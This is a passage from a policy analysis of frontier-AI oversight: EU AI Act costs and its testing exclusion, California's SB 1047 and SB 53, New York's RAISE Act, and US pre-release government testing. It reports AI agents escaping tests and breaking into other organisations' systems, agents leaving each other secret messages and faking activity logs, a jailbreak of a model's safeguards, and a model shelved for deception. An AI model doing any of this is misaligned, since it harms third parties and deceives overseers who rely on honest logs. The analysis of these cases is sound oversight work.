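The best-known estimates of cost per system date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. The Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification to add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated that a company without a quality management system would also spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company can spread that cost over all its products, so it falls hardest on a small firm with a single system.

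These forecasts date from three years before the Act became law, and the final text differs from the proposal. They are useful mainly for showing that the outside check was not expected to be the main expense. The European Parliament and Council wrote in 2026 that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected. They blamed delays in issuing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that were supposed to run the system. Their amendments let small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system. These firms and somewhat larger ones can also use a shorter documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

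Lawmakers also postponed the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers again cited missing standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities, which they thought would raise costs too much to justify keeping the original schedule.

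The two shortages make each other worse. A provider of face recognition software cannot assess itself without standards to follow, so late standards would have sent more providers to notified bodies when few were ready. To increase the number of available certifiers, the amended Act allows those already working under other EU product laws to check the AI requirements too, if national authorities have assessed their independence and competence. These certifiers must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This should help, but authorities will have only about six months to process applications filed close to that deadline before the duties for products begin.

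The postponement also reduces the number of systems that will ever be assessed. A provider that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before its duties start can keep selling that type without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without assessing it under the Act. The extra 16 months give companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

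For general-purpose models, the scarce resource is the Commission's own staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to a report Soares links to, the first formal requests for information went to more than 30 providers, so the unit has about one person for each. If it gave each provider's main model as much attention as the FDA gives a device in premarket approval, about one person-year, it would have time for little else. The Act's preference for documents over evaluations partly reflects this limit.

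The unit's workload is also growing. The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, with some exceptions. They also make the Commission responsible for assessing these systems before sale where the law requires an outside assessment. Lawmakers asked the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, but the request is in a recital, an explanatory part of the law, and does not commit the Commission to a number. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needs more political backing, money and expertise to act immediately.

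### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development of an AI system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening research on products that might never reach anyone. But most ex-interim scrutiny concerns the excluded activities. If the exclusion is broad, the Commission may have no authority over a model until the ex-interim stage has ended.

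The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Lawyers who think the exclusion protects the companies can point out that the incidents happened in testing, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company starts to sell or use something.

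The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. The Code of Practice also asks signatories to manage risks throughout development. This reading is easiest to defend for a model that the company has already released or goes on to release, because the model is clearly within the Act and the only dispute is when the duties apply. The reading is weaker for an experimental model that never leaves the company.

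Kwon and Casper make another argument, that a company ends the research stage when it puts a model to work internally, because the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's own use. The separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research would not cover a model that speeds up commercial development. However, under a recital that they rely on, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is also not obvious that an agent taking a security test is working for the company.

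Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. Although the agents reached real computers, this definition fits a planned trial in a hospital better than an unintended escape.

Incident reports raise the same problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report its July breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but that similar future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI informed the AI Office of that breach. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission evidently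 believes that the Act covers at least some testing incidents.

The exclusion may also fail to protect people it was meant for. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who post their code and models online alongside a paper could be liable under the Act, because publication may count as placing them on the market. On the broadest reading of the exclusion, a university group sharing a small model could have more duties than a large company testing its most capable model internally. A clearer law would base the exclusion on how a test could harm outsiders rather than on whether anyone has released the model.

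### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has so far used only the first of its powers, the power to demand information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

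OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

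As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. They said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would test the limits of the exclusion.

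## California and New York: disclosure instead of inspection

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of frontier model developers. A year later he signed one that mainly requires developers to publish accounts of their own safety work, and New York then passed a similar law. Both states chose disclosure, which costs much less than inspection, and the 2026 breach by OpenAI agents soon tested that choice.

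### SB 1047 and the veto

Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, summarises the duties in SB 1047. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures against critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, keep the results and add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

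Each developer would have hired an independent auditor to check all this, working to standards from a new state Board of Frontier Models, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that used $100 million of computation, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

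Opponents said the bill would hold back innovation to prevent harms that might never happen. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not estimate the cost of the audits either.

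Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by risk. A small specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape the rules, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic functions. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing, though he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

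The objection about size looks weak in hindsight, because the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that narrows its scope further. The wish for more evidence better explains the replacement.

### What developers must publish under SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies more on trust than on verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

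California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's default threshold for systemic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall only on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that when the law passed, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

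A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must cover the company's tests, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

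The state sets no standard for the framework, but the company has to follow the one it wrote. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company must also publish a transparency report on each new model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so state officials may first read it on the day the model is released. SB 53 therefore regulates what companies do during development but does not require anyone outside the company to check their work before release.

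### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 gives the state one regular source of information about models used only within the company. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This goes further than the EU's rules for such models. But the office does not receive the test data behind the summaries, and Kwon and Casper point out that it cannot independently verify them. They add that the law does not define "extensively" or say which changes to an internal model require an update between reports. The summaries are also confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public.

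Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
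- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A test designed to elicit such behaviour does not count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. If an employee proves that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

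Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed this group. The amendments removed contractors, so an outside tester or auditor who finds a problem has no protection under these rules. Employees outside the group are better protected than that title suggests. California's general whistleblower law still covers them if they report a violation of SB 53, which includes a large company breaking its own framework. It does not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

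Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties under the law but cannot be fined under this clause for neglecting them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53. The final version caps these fines at $1 million and $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law, the attorney general brings cases, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

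Large developers in New York will publish a framework and send the state quarterly summaries on internal use, as in California. Kwon and Casper identify three main differences. New York developers must report incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. They must also register with the state, so officials will know which companies to watch, though not which models those companies use internally. New York's act has no whistleblower protections. Neither state requires independent verification.

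| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Required | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | Ban on models posing unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Information on internal use | Audit records | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What disclosure costs and what it buys

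California gave the work to existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services reads incident reports and publishes a yearly summary, the attorney general does the same for whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection flagged the bill as having a fiscal effect, but these tasks need only a handful of people. None of the offices has to test a model or audit a company. The FDA, by comparison, spends about 2,077 staff hours on each premarket approval.

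The burden on developers is also light. A large company that released four models in a year would produce about nine documents: a reviewed framework, four summaries on internal use and four transparency reports. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the law would formalise what it and its main rivals already did. Business groups still called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, and warned that hackers might steal the quarterly summaries from the state.

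In return for this modest burden, the state gets a written promise that it can enforce later. An investigator can compare what the company did with what it promised, without first deciding how careful it should have been. This should make an audit triggered by harm quicker and its outcome harder to dispute. Anthropic also argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Under SB 53, a company can still cut them back, but it has to publish the change and justify it.

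Each company writes the framework it is held to. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so the threat of a fine gives a cautious company a reason to keep its framework vague. The state also has no routine way to discover a breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

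Redaction makes this worse. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises a federal proposal by OpenAI that would let companies write their own reports and decide what to withhold. Khan would have companies file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, who could check that it was complete. California requires developers to keep an unredacted version, but they don't have to file it.

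The fine alone is also unlikely to deter much. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A late audit may therefore fail to deter, as it did in the lender example with weak penalties. Bad publicity and other lawsuits may do more to keep companies honest.

### Why the 2026 breach did not require a report

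Mission Local reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Three of the four situations in the definition are easy to rule out. The breach was not a reportable theft of weights or loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The law lists an autonomous cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

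The fourth situation, deception of the developer, does not require an injury, so it is much less clear whether it applied here. An outside investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. This exclusion is narrower than the one Goyal and colleagues give as part of the reason for the lack of a report, which covers all behaviour in evaluations. The stronger reason for not reporting is that the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law does not explain how to judge that, and the developer makes the first judgement.

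Legislators had narrowed the definition in September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. An injury requirement makes much more sense in a law that compensates victims than in one meant to warn the state early, since a near miss can reveal as much about a model as an accident. A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable general aim, but a break-in at another company by a developer's agents is not a routine incident.

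New York's 72-hour deadline would not solve this problem, because a shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable in the first place.

### Enforcement so far

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

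In November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53 and are not subject to its incident definition or $1 million cap. SB 53 leaves such claims intact because its duties add to those under other laws.

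This is a harm-triggered audit in practice. The state could begin it because OpenAI had disclosed the breach, which SB 53 had not required.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. As of September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

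In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main requirements of the California and New York laws, and of a similar Illinois act, and then pre-empt the states. The plan would also add a federal evaluation before release and annual independent audits. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies, but Khan warns that pre-emption can take effect as soon as Congress passes it, whereas the evaluation methods and qualified auditors would take years to develop. In the meantime, companies could be free of state law with no working federal replacement.

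### Was transparency the right first step?

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes a strategy of starting with structured transparency and using the findings to design later rules, without halting work on a valuable technology. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the law "a critical first step". They argue that acting too early can entrench bad rules, while acting too late leaves people exposed. One of them co-led the working group behind the law's approach, so they are not entirely detached. They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the state learns of serious incidents.

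Others think the state lost time. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said the earlier bill could have led to mandatory audits and stronger duties to prevent a loss of control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked the state to strengthen it.

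It is hard to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. A yearly audit of a company's procedures could easily miss a software flaw in one internal test. The bill would more certainly have helped after the breach, by giving the attorney general a right to unredacted safety records.

The case for starting with transparency was strongest in 2025, when most of the evidence of such behaviour came from research settings. But a law meant to produce evidence should at least have ensured that the state learned of the breach. Widening the incident definition to include unauthorised access to other people's systems would fix this for little more than the cost of reading the extra reports. Checking whether companies follow their frameworks would cost far more, because it would require inspections inside the companies.

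## US government testing of frontier models before release

The US federal government tests some frontier models before release, but no law requires developers to submit them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, does much of the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. By mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, the news site Catenaa reports. In Britain the AI Security Institute, whose researchers ran the sandbagging game, also tests new models with the companies' consent.

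### What the voluntary agreements provide

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the test results, and not every frontier developer had one.

In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to get past the model's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours. That figure covers all the testers, so it doesn't show how much the two governments contributed. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range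 of forbidden abilities at once. Outside testers can also get very little time, and two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Later that month, Anthropic went further in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), committing to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside them, and a significant amount of computing capacity. The commitments do not include training data or training records.

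Under these terms the company pays for part of its own inspection. The FDA also charges the companies it reviews, but it pools their fees and pays its own reviewers. Government testers who borrow a developer's engineers and computers save public money and probably learn faster, but they also come to depend on the company they are testing.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made pre-release access a matter of national policy. Anthropic's April announcement that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking prompted the order. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order's text.

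The order gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order gives the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only a consulting role.

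Under the order, developers may ask whether a model they are developing is covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They may also help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Early access could be useful even if the tests change nothing about the model, because a bank or power company could repair weaknesses in its software before attackers had the same tool.

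An earlier draft allowed a review of up to 90 days. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. A 90-day review could last longer than the time between one model release and the next.

Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice calls for in most evaluations. One person working full time would work about 170 hours in that time, so it would take 12 people to match the hours the FDA spends on a premarket approval. The order provides no new money for this work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

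The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It does not measure whether a model could deceive its developer, escape control or help someone make a biological weapon, although CAISI and the companies may test for these separately.

### A finished model with little view of its training

The White House completed the framework for this testing in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, gives the main terms. The framework covers closed models (those with private weights) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

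At a meeting in early August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. The order would have allowed earlier contact, since a developer can ask about a model still in development. Sharing late makes sense for testing, because results for a half-trained model soon go out of date. But the government then sees little of how the company trained the model and has little time to get a serious flaw fixed. By then, the model could also already have been stolen or have escaped.

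The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and their own test results. These questions could give the government some access to the development process, but companies don't have to answer them.

The framework also excludes open models. Nobody can recall published weights, so the case for a check before release is strongest for these models, and the harm at stake makes their exclusion hard to justify.

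### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could act without the framework. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

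The order cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic, it followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

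Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

The order left Anthropic's customers without Fable 5 for those 19 days. The partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses lost it for at least two weeks. Even with the models back, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. In a letter included in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, five Democratic senators warned that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may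 turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, the senators noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order, but that could have had other causes.

The benefit is much harder to establish. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could have done everything in the Amazon report with models that stayed on sale, so the withdrawal protected almost nobody. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish a case against it. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both sets extraordinarily strong, but this account also comes from Anthropic.

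The episode also reflects poorly on testing before release. Government testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards, yet within three days of the launch a different part of the government treated one bypass as grounds for withdrawing the model. Either the tests had missed something important or the officials who acted disagreed with the testers about what mattered. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. An agreed threshold would have helped more than additional testing.

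### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this.

The request reportedly followed concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which draws on a report in The Information. The administration would approve customers case by case.

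CAISI ran more tests during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration gave its approval on 7 July. The public release came two days later, 13 days after the original date.

OpenAI complied but objected to the delay, saying that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including those who defend computer systems. The 13-day delay was short by the FDA's standards. But OpenAI also lost control over who its first customers were, which may matter more than the delay to a company competing for business and to the firms that did not get early access.

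The review may have improved the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is the best public evidence that the testing helped, but it is weak. The changes could have closed serious gaps or merely satisfied officials, and Altman had good reason to praise a government that could delay his next model.

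OpenAI had also tested the model itself, and reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A small government team would struggle to match that, so it probably adds most by testing what the company overlooked or by using classified knowledge of how attackers work.

### Is the arrangement a licensing system?

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official relied on this to dispute that the administration had approved GPT-5.6, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

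Critics on both the left and the right dispute that the programme is voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it became a system of mandatory approval within a month. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the order of events. The government forced one company's models off the market, then two weeks later asked its main rival to hold back a release, and the rival agreed. Techopedia also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's Sam Altman to warn against a public release without approval, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the other claims.

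The critics seem right about how the arrangement worked that summer. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want the limited release, and the treatment of Anthropic probably influenced its decision to accept one. But both episodes happened before the framework was complete, so they show less about how officials have used it since August.

The testing arrangement has a weaker legal basis than an ordinary licensing system. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing by executive order without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. By asking for cooperation instead, the administration avoided defending its requirements in court. A company that cooperates under pressure gives up the protections of a formal licence, such as published standards and a right to appeal.

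De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of procedure. The 30-day limit, for example, has no defined starting point, no rules on extensions and no stated consequence when it expires. De Mooy proposes that the company be free to release its model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. The company could then appeal to a different authority. De Mooy also wants published criteria for choosing early customers, since about 100 organisations had received access without such criteria.

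Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to court review. Much of the dispute is therefore about who writes the rules and whether anyone can challenge a decision, and less about whether the government should ever block a release.

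### What secrecy hides

CAISI published some findings from its tests before the order. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarises. The government still receives the results.

There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them, as Gillis and Spiess warned about lenders. Detailed results could also show an attacker what a model can do.

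These reasons don't extend to the framework, which is not classified. An official told The Next Web that its being unclassified did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees no justification for hiding relatively safe information such as the definition of a covered model. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption and computer hardware as a useful precedent, because the government published the technical thresholds and kept its methods of assessment classified.

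Secrecy may also reduce participation. People familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that companies that were not there might not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. The companies at the meeting were the largest developers, so a smaller developer with a dangerous model could easily decline to take part.

It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the programme is worthwhile. In the lender example, the regulator could compare the cost of an inspection with its benefit because it knew how often an inspection would change its decision. A similar calculation here would need the number of models reviewed, the staff time spent, the length of any delay, and how often testing led to a change or a restriction. The government could publish these figures each year without revealing what any model can do, and De Mooy recommends doing so.

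The administration has resisted pressure to publish the framework. In their August letter, the senators asked for its standards, legal authority and appeals process within 30 days. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies faced a lawsuit by early September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that the framework was still secret in mid-October. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

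### Bills to make testing compulsory

Congress could replace the voluntary arrangement with a legal duty. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act (S.5061). According to the law firm King & Spalding, its main requirement is that developers give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the material developers would have to supply and the proposed fines.

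| | Executive order of June 2026 | S.5061 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At least 21 days before sale |
| What the developer provides | Access to the model | Model weights and runtime details |
| Fine for not taking part | None | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available |

Having the weights would let the NSA train a model further to look for hidden abilities, as the auditors did in the sandbagging game. The NSA would also have to protect copies of several companies' weights, which would be valuable to thieves. A fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, though a leading developer could still afford it. Even this bill would not provide routine access to training data or internal records.

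On 29 September 2026 a single senator's objection stopped a bill to require safety reviews, so federal testing continued to depend on the companies' consent and the administration's discretion. The Senate can pass a bill quickly without a recorded vote only if no member objects, so the bill's failure is little evidence of how many senators supported it.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

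The day before that objection, news emerged that OpenAI had voluntarily stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

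This is good evidence that testing before release can find serious problems, and that a company will sometimes act on them even when doing so hurts its business. OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market. Its staff had advantages that the government's testers lack, including full access to the model, knowledge of how they had trained it, and the ability to change it.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that companies can manage without a regulator. OpenAI made it after a summer in which its agents broke into another company's computers and California opened an investigation, so outside pressure may have contributed. Outsiders hear when a company withholds a model, but not when it releases one despite a bad result. OpenAI also set the standard that the model failed, and could have lowered it.

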